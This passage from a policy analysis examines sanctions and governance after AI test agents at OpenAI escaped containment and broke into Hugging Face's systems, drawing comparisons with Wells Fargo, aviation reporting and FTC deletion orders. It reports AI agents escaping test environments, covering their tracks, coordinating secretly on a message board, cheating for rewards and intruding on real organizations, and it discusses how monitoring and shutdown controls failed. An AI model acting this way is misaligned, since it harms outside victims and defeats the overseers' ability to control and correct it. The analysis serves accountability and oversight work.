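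| Pause | The company's board or a court | Inspect computing records and make unannounced visits |
| Withdrawal of a model | A court or the European Commission | Try to use the model, and inspect the company's servers |
| Deletion of a model or data | A court, or the FTC through a settlement | Require a sworn statement and search the company's storage |

### Reporting duties

SB 53 doesn't require developers to report most near misses, but a court order could. If an order had required OpenAI to report every escape from a test's restrictions within three days, the company would have had to report the May escape by about 29 May and the activity of 27 June by about 30 June. The second deadline was a week before OpenAI restarted the tests. Somebody would have had to collect the facts for these reports, so the security leaders might have learned about the agents' message board in time.

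A report can prevent harm only if the person who receives it can understand it quickly and act on it. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, no power to stop a test. Companies can also report only what they have noticed, and they have a reason to understate it.

### Outside monitors

A monitor can look for problems that a company has missed or would rather not report. Courts can impose one on a large technology company. In 2013 a federal judge found that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise the price of e-books, and she appointed a lawyer, Michael Bromwich, to monitor its antitrust compliance. Apple objected to his requests to interview senior executives and to a bill of about $138,000 for his first two weeks, but an appeals court upheld the appointment. When his appointment ended after two years, the Justice Department said that Apple had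 put meaningful compliance policies in place, despite a difficult relationship with Bromwich.

Bromwich mostly checked policies and training. A monitor at OpenAI would need constant access to agents' logs and engineers who could read them. METR and Redwood have much of this expertise, and a judge could give a monitor access to the weeks that OpenAI excluded from their review.

Monitors who hope for similar work elsewhere have a reason to be lenient, because the company usually pays them and often helps choose them. Their reports can also remain secret. In 2017 a federal appeals court refused to release a monitor's report on the bank HSBC, which had admitted to failures in its controls against money laundering.

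A monitor who visited OpenAI once a month would probably have missed the chance to prevent the intrusion, because the agents were back on the internet about a day after the restart. A monitor who received immediate alerts could have asked on 27 June whether the message board was still in use. But a monitor normally cannot halt a test, and might have needed several days to persuade a judge to halt it.

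### Approval before dangerous tests

A court could bar OpenAI from running certain tests until an outsider approves them. The October 2025 agreements may already give the foundation's Safety and Security Committee a similar power.

A rule requiring an outsider's approval would have applied to the decision of 7 July. The outsider might have made the same mistake as OpenAI's staff, who had fixed the weaknesses they knew about but did not foresee that the agents would find others. But an outsider who knew about the earlier escapes and had no deadline to meet would have had good reason to insist on monitoring, which might have warned staff in time to stop the test.

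It is hard to decide which tests should need approval. An order covering every test would make the approver review a huge number of routine ones, while an order covering only "dangerous" tests would let OpenAI decide which tests were dangerous. A more precise rule could require approval whenever an unreleased model can run code, the company has switched off the model's safeguards, and that model or a closely related one has scored above a set level at hacking. OpenAI could still try to avoid the rule by splitting a large test into small ones, so the order should treat related runs as one test.

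### A pause

In August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI demanding a pause. OpenAI can ignore that demand unless a court orders it to comply.

The July timeline strongly supports a pause. The intrusion began two days after OpenAI restarted the tests, so leaving them off would have prevented it, at least temporarily. To reduce the danger rather than just postpone it, the order would have had to set conditions for restarting, such as turning on monitoring and letting an outsider attack the repaired system. Without such conditions, a pause could also last indefinitely, because nobody would know when OpenAI had done enough.

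On 12 November four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in San Francisco, seeking to halt advanced AI development (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*). Suing five companies avoids the objection that OpenAI is being singled out. But OpenAI's failures in May and June are poor evidence for stopping another company's work, and "advanced AI" would be very hard to define in an order. A narrower order, pausing hacking tests run with the safeguards off at a company whose agents keep escaping, is much easier to defend.

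### Withdrawing or shutting down a model

Withdrawing a released model also affects customers who did nothing wrong, so it needs a stronger justification. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. In June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

Ordering a company to withdraw a model from sale would not have prevented the July intrusion, because the main model involved was an unreleased prototype. A court could instead order a company to stop running all copies of a research model, but outsiders would struggle to check that it had. Even OpenAI overlooked one version for four days when it shut down the models in July.

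SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have required developers to build in a full shutdown capability before training a model. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act is named after the same idea. A reliable switch might have helped OpenAI stop the last version sooner. It would not have prevented the intrusion, because OpenAI was already able to keep the tests off after the early July break-in and chose to restart them.

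### Deleting models or data

Deletion is the most severe measure because a company that complies cannot get the model back. The FTC has ordered it several times against companies that built algorithms with data they should not have had. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, because the company loses what it made through the misconduct.

In 2021 the FTC reached such a settlement with Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the agency, Everalbum told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but the feature was on by default for most users. The company had used millions of faces from users' photos to develop face recognition technology, and it kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement required it to delete those photos, the facial data it had extracted and any models it had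 developed with them. The company said it had already replaced its main model with one that did not use the app's data, so the order may have had little effect on its business.

Everalbum's technology had a narrow purpose, and the improperly used photos were an important part of its training data. A large general model learns from far more text and images, and the illegally collected part may be tiny. Suppose a company spent $500 million to train a model and collected 0.1% of the data illegally. A proportionate share of the cost would be $500,000. But training spreads the influence of each document across billions of numbers in the model, and researchers have no reliable way to remove it afterward. To be sure of removing it, the company would have to retrain the model from scratch, spending another $500 million.

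Developers also use the outputs of one model to train the next. If an order covered everything derived from the original model, it could apply to most of a company's products. Everalbum and most other companies agreed to deletion in settlements, so courts have not decided how far the FTC could go against a developer that contested an order.

Deleting a whole model also fits the July case poorly, because the problem was how OpenAI tested its models, not the data it used to train them. A narrower order, requiring OpenAI to delete the code, datasets and credentials its agents took and any model it trained on them, would be more sensible. Deleting the research models that carried out the attack could even help OpenAI by destroying evidence that investigators may need. A court could let an outside custodian keep a sealed copy of those models until the lawsuits end.

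## The case for restraint

People who oppose severe sanctions can accept that OpenAI made serious mistakes. They worry that if officials treat a frank account of an accident as a confession, other developers will publish less, and the public will find out about the next dangerous model later. They also argue that OpenAI has already suffered for its mistakes and changed its practices, and that punishing it alone would help competitors that run similar tests.

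### A failure that other developers share

In May 2026, two months before the intrusion, METR reviewed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, it documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping from test environments or covering their tracks. If agents do this at several companies, the fault may lie with the technology, and singling out OpenAI looks arbitrary.

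After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic checked its own tests, and its findings strengthened this argument. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside testing company, had left them connected. One model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

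Courts have long refused to treat common practice as a complete defense. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand decided a case about two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm. With working radios, the crews would have heard a weather warning, but most tug owners did not supply them. Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. OpenAI's position is weaker than the tug owners' because it already used monitoring software on other work.

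The two companies also failed in different ways. OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier, and its staff restarted the tests after seeing earlier agents do the same. Claude used a connection that nobody had closed, and Anthropic says it did not know the connection was open. But Anthropic was much slower to notice, finding intrusions that dated back months only because OpenAI's incident had prompted it to look. Failures at several developers are a good reason to adopt rules that bind all of them, rather than to excuse any one of them.

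### Whether "rogue" hides management decisions

Nguyen and colleagues argue that people at OpenAI set the agents' goals and limits, and that there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. Yet the word "rogue" makes the failure sound like something no manager could have prevented. They also warn that investigators risk "building the company's defense for it" if they begin by asking why a model misbehaved.

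OpenAI's own findings largely support them. According to OpenAI, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. The company had set very persistent agents to work on problems that were often impossible. It later found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran them with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT.

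The models' behavior still matters, because some agents that found the message board recognized the attack as wrong and refused to join it. Better training might have led more of them to refuse. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes the opposite criticism to Nguyen and colleagues, arguing that OpenAI treats a deep problem with its models as "mostly prosaic."

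Both criticisms can be right, because managers also decide how to train a model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model then tended to break out of its test environment and attack outside systems. The same model misbehaved less without this training. If an agent goes "rogue," investigators can still ask who approved its training and whether anyone had checked the exercises.

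### Whether punishment discourages disclosure

OpenAI's August reports included damaging admissions about its monitoring and its response to early warnings. California sued less than three months later. Lawyers for another company would probably now advise it to leave such admissions out.

Outside investigators feel this pressure too. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators wrote that they did not want to discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after an accident. They acknowledged that this affected their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, but they stood by their conclusions.

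Sanctions can discourage companies from disclosing accidents. Suppose a company discovers that its agents have broken into another company, which has not noticed. If the first company stays silent, there is a 10% chance that someone will find out. With a $50 million fine in either case, silence costs it $5 million on average and disclosure costs $50 million. Officials could make disclosure cheaper than silence by cutting the fine for companies that report themselves to less than $5 million, or by keeping that fine at $50 million and raising the fine for concealment to more than $500 million. Sanctions can be severe without discouraging disclosure, as long as the penalty for hiding an accident is much larger than the penalty for reporting it.

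Anthropic continued to disclose incidents while officials were investigating the industry:

- On 9 September, in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it reported a fourth intrusion, from January, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no others as serious.
- On 9 October, in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), it reported that Claude had run commands on a server by exploiting a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal.
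- On 23 October, in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it analyzed tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had first reported the problem in August. In nine of 43 runs, Claude had gone beyond the test and affected real people and organizations.

In one of the government cases, a Claude model told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

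The two October reports came after the Federal Trade Commission confirmed it was investigating both companies, so an investigation alone evidently does not silence a developer. Anthropic may also have wanted to look more open than its rival. A lawsuit is a bigger threat than an investigation, and it is too early to tell whether California's lawsuit will make developers more secretive.

The consequences for Anthropic have been milder so far. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks. Anthropic says it also agreed to let METR investigate for an initial eight weeks. IANS reported that the October disclosures prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems. No public authority appears to have sued Anthropic over the intrusions. Officials may be rewarding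 it for finding the intrusions itself, or they may consider OpenAI's decision to restart its tests more serious.

### How aviation protects people who report mistakes

US aviation has protected people who report mistakes for about 50 years. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA took over the reports.

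A pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller who makes or sees a mistake sends NASA a report. Analysts may call to ask for details. They then remove anything that identifies the person, add the case to a public database and warn the industry about urgent hazards. The FAA may not use the report to punish the person who sent it. If the FAA learns of the violation in another way, it can still record it, but it waives any fine or suspension on these conditions:

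- The person sent the report within ten days.
- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA had not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

NASA does not keep reports of crimes or accidents anonymous, and passes them to the authorities.

This program protects individuals. The FAA's separate program for airlines is a closer model for an AI developer. An airline can avoid a fine for an inadvertent violation if it tells the FAA before the agency finds out, stops the violation immediately and fixes the cause. In 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed inspections for cracks on dozens of planes, but kept flying them for days. The FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million.

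OpenAI would have struggled to qualify under similar rules, because it did not report the intrusion first and had resumed testing after several warnings. Anthropic has a better claim, because it stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of a problem, and the first two victims it reached had not noticed anything.

The comparison with aviation is weaker in other respects. The FAA licenses pilots and can ground planes, and independent federal investigators examine serious accidents whether or not the airline cooperates. No US agency has comparable powers over AI developers, so copying only aviation's leniency would omit the powers that make it safe. Anonymity would also be hard to preserve, because only a few companies build the most powerful models and readers could easily guess which one had lost control of 1,200 agents.

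Protection for individual employees is easier to copy. If the responders of 27 June had been able to report the message board to an outside body without risking their jobs, someone with more time might have asked what the agents were using it for. Victims could still seek compensation under such a program, just as they can sue an airline after a pilot reports to NASA.

### What OpenAI has already changed

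OpenAI's supporters can point to substantial reforms. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it intended to release, and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. It moved staff to safety and security work and began isolating its tests more strictly. It also examined records of earlier training and found that cheating and unauthorized communication between agents had become more common during a run that contributed to the main model involved.

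Under a new rule that might have prevented the intrusion, responders should pause an activity when it triggers one of the monitoring software's most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, responders confirmed that the activity was real but let the run continue. They should have paused it if the new rule had been in force and the alert had counted as that severe. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who may stop a test and who may approve restarting it.

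Some of these reforms were still plans when OpenAI announced them. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it was still "developing" tools to halt tests across the company and working on a way to end a test automatically if staff did not answer an alert. The company can also drop a voluntary rule when a deadline approaches. A court order could make the promises binding, and would add little burden if OpenAI was keeping them anyway.

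The outside review did not assess the reforms. METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI to leave out how well its safeguards worked, the extent of the security breach, the quality of its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. They also did not examine whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern. According to METR, OpenAI formally set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The investigators could not run the main model themselves.

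METR had some independence. It took no payment, although it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the review, but METR reported that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where noted. The review is therefore good evidence about the agents, but it cannot show whether OpenAI has fixed its management. OpenAI's own report does not show this either. As Mowshowitz complained, it contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning, so readers cannot learn why anyone thought it safe to continue.

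### The dismissed safety staff

OpenAI's dismissal of three members of its safety team, first reported on 1 October, made its reforms harder to trust. The three were Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, researchers who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a program manager. Korbak was also METR's technical contact. Forlini (2026) reported both sides' accounts in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

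OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information" and that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not give specific reasons or connect the dismissals to METR or the intrusion. The company has repeatedly denied punishing them for speaking up about safety or working with outsiders, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

In a joint letter published on 8 October, the three denied leaking concerns about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model, and denied any foul play in their dealings with METR. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said that the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that its IT department had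 not acted on her request to remove it. According to Roose and Newton (2026), in *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well*, Balesni and Korbak later said OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who misuse confidential information, and it may have legal reasons not to discuss the details. But an unexplained dismissal can frighten colleagues even if it was justified. The letter said that current employees were afraid to speak, and it raised the concern that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. This weakens OpenAI's claim that its openness deserves leniency, because the company can disclose only the problems that its employees are willing to report. State investigators could compare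 the company's stated reasons with its personnel records and its messages to METR.

### What the incident has cost OpenAI

Another argument for restraint is that customers and investors already punish careless companies. The only cost that anyone appears to have measured is small. By early August, OpenAI had used 3 million hours of computing on specialized AI chips to investigate the incident. Forlini estimated that this was likely worth about $7 million, which OpenAI earns in less than three hours at a revenue of $24 billion a year. She noted that the company may have taken the computing from its existing research budget, in which case it spent nothing extra.

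Delays probably cost more. OpenAI referred to "significant cost and delays" but gave no figure. If a two-week pause delayed a model that would bring in $10 million a day, the company would receive $140 million less during those two weeks. It might recover much of that later, unless customers had moved to a competitor.

There is no public count of how many customers left OpenAI because of the intrusion. Investors' reaction is also hard to measure because the company's shares are not publicly traded. Forlini expected OpenAI's handling of the incident to affect the share price when it first sells shares to the public. If investors valued an $850 billion company 1% lower, its owners would lose $8.5 billion, more than most plausible fines.

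But investors may not react that strongly, since the study of British fines suggests they care little about harm to outsiders. Customers who see no change in ChatGPT have little reason to leave either.

### Whether foreign rivals would gain

American courts have little practical power over a developer in China that has no business or property in the United States. If courts stop an American company from testing its models, a foreign competitor can catch up without adopting any of the same safeguards. OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach comparable hacking abilities soon. On this view, a severe sanction would slow the company that has just learned from an accident and do nothing to prevent the next accident at another company.

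Anthropic made a related point in August, saying it would put safety ahead of speed within the company but that slowing the whole field required coordination between governments and companies. It called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing." A company has an obvious interest in having any limit also bind its competitors, but the concern about a race is reasonable.

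How much a foreign rival gains depends on the sanction. Suppose OpenAI is six months ahead of its nearest foreign competitor. A six-month halt could use up the whole lead, while a two-week pause would use up about a twelfth of it. OpenAI has already chosen to pause some of its training for that long. Paying Hugging Face's repair costs or keeping monitoring software on would hardly slow its research. Even a long halt would first help Anthropic and Google, which are subject to the same American courts. Some sanctions also reach foreign companies, since the European Union can fine any developer that offers a general-purpose model on its market, wherever it is based.

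## Whether a new board changes how a company behaves

Replacing a few directors would hardly slow OpenAI's research or help a foreign rival, so even someone who opposes severe sanctions could accept it. But it would make the next test safer only if the new directors ran the company differently. OpenAI has already replaced almost its whole board once, which gives some evidence on whether they would.

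### How OpenAI's board lost in November 2023

In November 2023, a six-member nonprofit board had full legal control of OpenAI's business, and investors had no seats on it. On 17 November, four of the directors removed the other two, Sam Altman and the chair, Greg Brockman, from the board. They also dismissed Altman as chief executive. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but they gave no examples.

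Brockman then resigned as OpenAI's president. According to Fortune (2023), the interim chief executive, Mira Murati, tried to rehire Altman. By Sunday night the board had replaced her with Emmett Shear, a cofounder of the video service Twitch. Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run an in-house research group. On Monday about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow them unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, signed the employees' letter and said he regretted his part.

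On Tuesday night OpenAI agreed to take Altman back. Only one of the six directors, Adam D'Angelo, kept his seat, as Fortune (2023) reported.

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but they could not make anyone work for the person they chose. Microsoft supplied most of OpenAI's money and computing power, had a license to much of its technology, and was offering its staff jobs. Many employees had also been expecting to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the chief executive's dismissal put that deal in doubt. If nearly all the staff had left, the board would have had almost no one to run the company's models.

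The board also weakened its own position by having no lasting successor ready and by surprising the people whose support it needed. Directors who dismissed an executive over the July 2026 intrusion could make a stronger case to employees, because OpenAI has already published much of the evidence. A smaller decision, such as pausing a test or replacing a head of security, would be less likely to cause a mass resignation, because few engineers would give up valuable shares over it.

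### What the review found, and who disputes it

Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, chose the law firm WilmerHale to review the crisis and oversaw its work, according to OpenAI (2023). The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI did not publish their report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) noted, but it released a summary in March 2024.

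According to OpenAI's summary, the old board had described its reasons accurately and acted within its discretion, but it had rushed, had not investigated fully, and had not given Altman a chance to respond. WilmerHale concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal." It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Altman then rejoined the board.

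Two of the directors who left, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, gave a different account in *The Economist* in May 2024. They wrote that senior leaders had told them Altman was creating a culture of lying, and they concluded that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves. Toner said separately that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that the review had rejected the idea that a safety concern made the dismissal necessary, and that they had found Altman forthcoming with them.

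The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. Part-time directors learn about a company's safety mainly from its executives, so a chief executive who misinforms them creates a safety problem even if no particular product is dangerous. Outsiders cannot determine whether Altman misinformed directors when all they have is a summary released by the board that had kept him.

By the time of the July intrusion, OpenAI had a largely new board, new governance rules and an anonymous hotline for employees, yet its staff restarted the tests. This is only weak evidence against replacing directors again, because OpenAI chose the new board to end a crisis over its chief executive, not to fix the supervision of hacking tests.

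### Wells Fargo's new directors and the cap on its growth

The American bank Wells Fargo is a better test, because regulators checked its conduct for years after its leaders changed. Under pressure to meet sales targets, its employees had opened as many as 3.5 million accounts without customers' permission. The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees over five years but kept the targets, and the misconduct continued. In September 2016 two federal agencies and the city of Los Angeles fined it $185 million. The chief executive, John Stumpf, resigned the next month.

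Wells Fargo's board replaced its chief executive, John Stumpf, with Timothy Sloan, who had worked at the bank for 29 years. Sloan promised largely to continue Stumpf's strategy for restoring the bank's reputation. The bank was no closer to satisfying its regulators when Sloan left in March 2019 than when he started, according to the House Financial Services Committee Republicans' *Uniquely Flawed* (2020).

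In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, which supervises large US banks, barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, until it improved its governance and risk controls. The bank could still take deposits and make loans. Wells Fargo also agreed to replace four directors within the year, according to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018).

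To have the cap lifted, the bank had to write plans that the Federal Reserve accepted, carry them out, and pass an outside review. The first review was due by the end of September 2018, and the bank said it was confident that it would comply (Wells Fargo, 2018). The Federal Reserve rejected the bank's first plans in May 2018 as "materially incomplete" and its revised plans in March 2019.

*The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Financial Services Committee, describes the board's part in the delay. The board's chair, Elizabeth Duke, was a former Federal Reserve governor, so she knew how bank supervision worked. Yet shortly before she became chair, she had asked a regulator why it was writing to her instead of the manager responsible. The board gave Sloan a $2 million bonus for 2018, the year the cap began. When Duke drafted an explanation for shareholders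 that mentioned the "substantial" work remaining, Sloan asked her to delete the word because readers might conclude that the cap would not end soon.

The committee never adopted the Democratic report, and the two parties disagreed about whether Wells Fargo was too big to manage. But the Republicans agreed that the board had failed to hold executives accountable. Karen Peetz, who joined the board in 2017 and led its risk committee, told investigators that the board should have removed Sloan sooner.

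Sloan announced his departure about two weeks after another regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, told the board that he was reluctant to make the changes needed. Charles Scharf, an outsider who had run the bank BNY Mellon, took over in October 2019. Duke resigned in March 2020, along with James Quigley, who chaired the board of the main banking subsidiary.

Even then, progress was slow. Regulators fined Wells Fargo $250 million in 2021 for falling behind on its repairs, and another $1.7 billion in 2022 for mistreating customers, although some of that conduct was older. In 2024 the Comptroller's office ordered it to improve its controls against money laundering, which Warren (2024) cited when objecting to lifting the cap. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025, more than seven years after imposing it, and ended the rest of the order in March 2026.

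### Which change did the work

The sequence at Wells Fargo helps to separate the effects of new directors, a new chief executive and outside pressure.

| Period | Leaders | Outside pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 to January 2018 | New chief executive from inside the bank | Fines and orders to improve | Regulators reject the bank's plans |
| February 2018 to March 2019 | Same chief executive, four directors replaced | Growth cap added | Federal Reserve rejects two sets of plans |
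| October 2019 to June 2025 | Chief executive from outside, new chairs | Cap remains, with more fines | Federal Reserve lifts the cap after more than five years |

The bank's plans kept failing while Sloan remained in charge, so replacing four directors was clearly not enough. The cap was not enough either, at least for its first year. The bank improved most after it had both an outside chief executive and the cap. Scharf always ran the bank under pressure from regulators, so nobody can tell how much he would have achieved without it.

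The cap on Wells Fargo's assets probably mattered because its cost, unlike that of a fine, kept growing until the bank satisfied the Federal Reserve. From the end of 2017 to the end of 2024, Wells Fargo's assets stayed just under $2 trillion, while those of its rival JPMorgan Chase grew from about $2.5 trillion to $4 trillion.

Such pressure can also encourage a company to do whatever looks best to the regulator. Sloan's edit is a small example. The bank also submitted many vague documents, and one official said it often sent a "plan for a plan." The Federal Reserve limited this problem by rejecting weak plans and requiring evidence that the bank had carried out the good ones.

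When the cap ended, Wells Fargo's chair, Steven Black, praised Scharf and his team, according to ABF Journal. The Federal Reserve governor Barr (2025), in *Statement on Wells Fargo Asset Cap Termination by Governor Michael S. Barr*, credited management, the board and strict supervision, and warned that all three had to continue. Barr's account fits the record better, since regulators had also helped to push Sloan out. Without their pressure, the bank might have waited much longer for a new chief executive.

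### What studies of leadership turnover show

Companies often lose directors after misconduct. Srinivasan (2005), in *Consequences of Financial Reporting Failure for Outside Directors*, studied 409 companies that had to correct their published earnings. Where the correction lowered earnings, director turnover over the next three years was 48%, compared with 33% at companies with similar financial performance. Srinivasan did not test whether the companies behaved better afterward.

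The most relevant evidence on repeat failures comes from data breaches. Say and Vasudeva (2020), in *Learning from Digital Failures*, followed 1,807 large US companies between 2005 and 2016, 108 of which suffered a breach. After a breach, a company became about ten times as likely to replace its technology chief. Companies that did so had an estimated 32% higher risk of another breach, but the difference was not statistically significant and, with so few breaches, could easily be chance.

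Companies that sold off unrelated businesses had an estimated 58% lower risk of another breach, though this result misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Say and Vasudeva suggest that a simpler company can apply the same security practices everywhere. The finding still suggests that a company may reduce its risk more by changing how it works than by dismissing the executive in charge.

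*Meet the new boss*, a university thesis, reports a similar result for chief executives. It covers large US companies from 2000 to 2024 and uses a database of penalties imposed by public authorities. Dismissing the chief executive after misconduct did not significantly reduce the risk of more misconduct, even when the successor came from outside. A thesis deserves less weight than a published study, but this result is a reason not to assume that every outsider will do what Scharf did.

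There is also good evidence that leaders affect how a company behaves. In his doctoral research, *Three Essays on Misconduct and Reporting Outcomes*, Kutter (2022) examined 28,590 violations by US companies between 2000 and 2018 and estimated how much their number depended on who was chief executive. Differences between chief executives made up at least 56% of the variation that his model could explain, which is a smaller share of all variation. If the model explained 40% of the total, for example, chief executives would account for at least 22% of it.

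These findings are compatible. A chief executive can have a large influence on misconduct even if dismissing one does little on average, because the board may choose a similar successor. Kutter also found that chief executives who were better at generating revenue or pleasing investors tended to run companies with slightly more violations of labor, safety and environmental rules. A board that looks for the best commercial record may therefore choose another chief executive under whom the company commits violations.

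### Why cause is hard to establish

Companies that replace a leader usually also hire compliance staff, rewrite bonus plans and face closer inspection. If misconduct then falls, the new leader may get credit for the inspectors' work. Inspectors may also find more old violations, which would make a good new leader look bad.

Companies that dismiss their leaders also differ from those that keep them. Suppose the badly run companies in an industry have a 40% chance of another accident, and the rest have a 20% chance. Only the badly run ones dismiss their chief executives, and this cuts their risk to 30%, preventing a quarter of the accidents they would otherwise have had. A researcher who simply compared the two groups would find an accident rate of 30% at the companies that dismissed someone and 20% at the others, and might wrongly conclude that dismissals are harmful.

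Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing similar companies or by studying leaders who left for unrelated reasons, such as illness. Say and Vasudeva adjusted for differences between companies, but no adjustment can account for everything a board knew when it dismissed someone. The studies therefore do not prove that replacement fails, but they do make it hard to argue that replacement is a sufficient remedy.

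### What new directors would need at OpenAI

New directors can do more to change a company's behavior if they understand the risks, get information that executives have not filtered, and can stop dangerous work. It also helps if someone outside the company checks the results. OpenAI meets some of these conditions better than others.

Expertise is the easiest quality to find in a director. Zico Kolter, who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, is a professor of machine learning, and Paul Christiano has spent much of his career on AI safety. But Duke did not oversee Wells Fargo effectively despite her experience at the Federal Reserve, so appointing more experts to OpenAI's board would probably achieve little by itself.

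A bigger weakness is that directors rely on staff for information. In early July, even OpenAI's security leaders did not know about the agents' message board, so a new director who relied on them would not have known either. The problem was more deliberate at Wells Fargo, where until 2017 a bank policy let staff withhold documents from the board by treating them as confidential legal advice. The foundation could give its committee a few engineers who answer only to the committee and receive severe alerts at the same time as OpenAI's managers. Employees would also need to trust that they could speak to those engineers without losing their jobs, and the dismissals in the fall made that harder.

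The committee can halt a release, but its power over internal tests is less clear. The foundation could clarify this by requiring the committee's approval before staff restart a test from which agents have escaped. This rule would be much easier to enforce than the 2023 dismissal, because employees would not have to accept a new chief executive and investors would not have to risk their whole stake.

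OpenAI has no regulator comparable to the Federal Reserve. State attorneys general have no examiners inside the company who approve its safety plans and later check whether they work. In California's case, a court could provide part of this oversight by ordering that any pause in testing last until an outsider confirms that the safeguards work. Like the Wells Fargo cap, this would give OpenAI a reason not to delay, but unlike the cap, it would let the rest of the business grow.

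The foundation should replace any committee members who knew about the earlier escapes and could have kept the tests suspended. But if executives didn't tell the committee about the escapes, new directors would also be uninformed until those executives left or the committee had its own source of information.

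## What victims receive when the harm exceeds the company's assets

Even a fully informed board has a reason to spend too little on safety if the worst accident would cost more than the company could pay. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell.

### Why limited assets weaken the incentive to be careful

Shavell compared what society would want a company to spend on care with what the company would choose for itself. Society wants to minimize the total of safety spending and expected harm:

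x + p(x) × H

Here x is the spending on care, H is the harm an accident would do, and p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as spending rises. A company with assets A can never lose more than A, so it minimizes a different total:

x + p(x) × min(H, A)

The term min(H, A) is the smaller of H and A. If the company can pay for all the harm, the two totals are equal and it chooses the right amount of care.

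Suppose an accident would cause $100 billion of harm, the company has $20 billion in assets, and spending another $300 million on precautions would cut the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.5%.

| | Without the extra care | With the extra care |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost to society | $1 billion | $800 million |
| Expected cost to the company | $200 million | $400 million |

The extra care costs $300 million and reduces expected harm by $500 million, so it is worth buying. But it reduces the company's expected payments by only $100 million, so the company does not buy it. The spending would make financial sense for the company only if it had at least $60 billion to lose, because 0.5% of $60 billion is $300 million.

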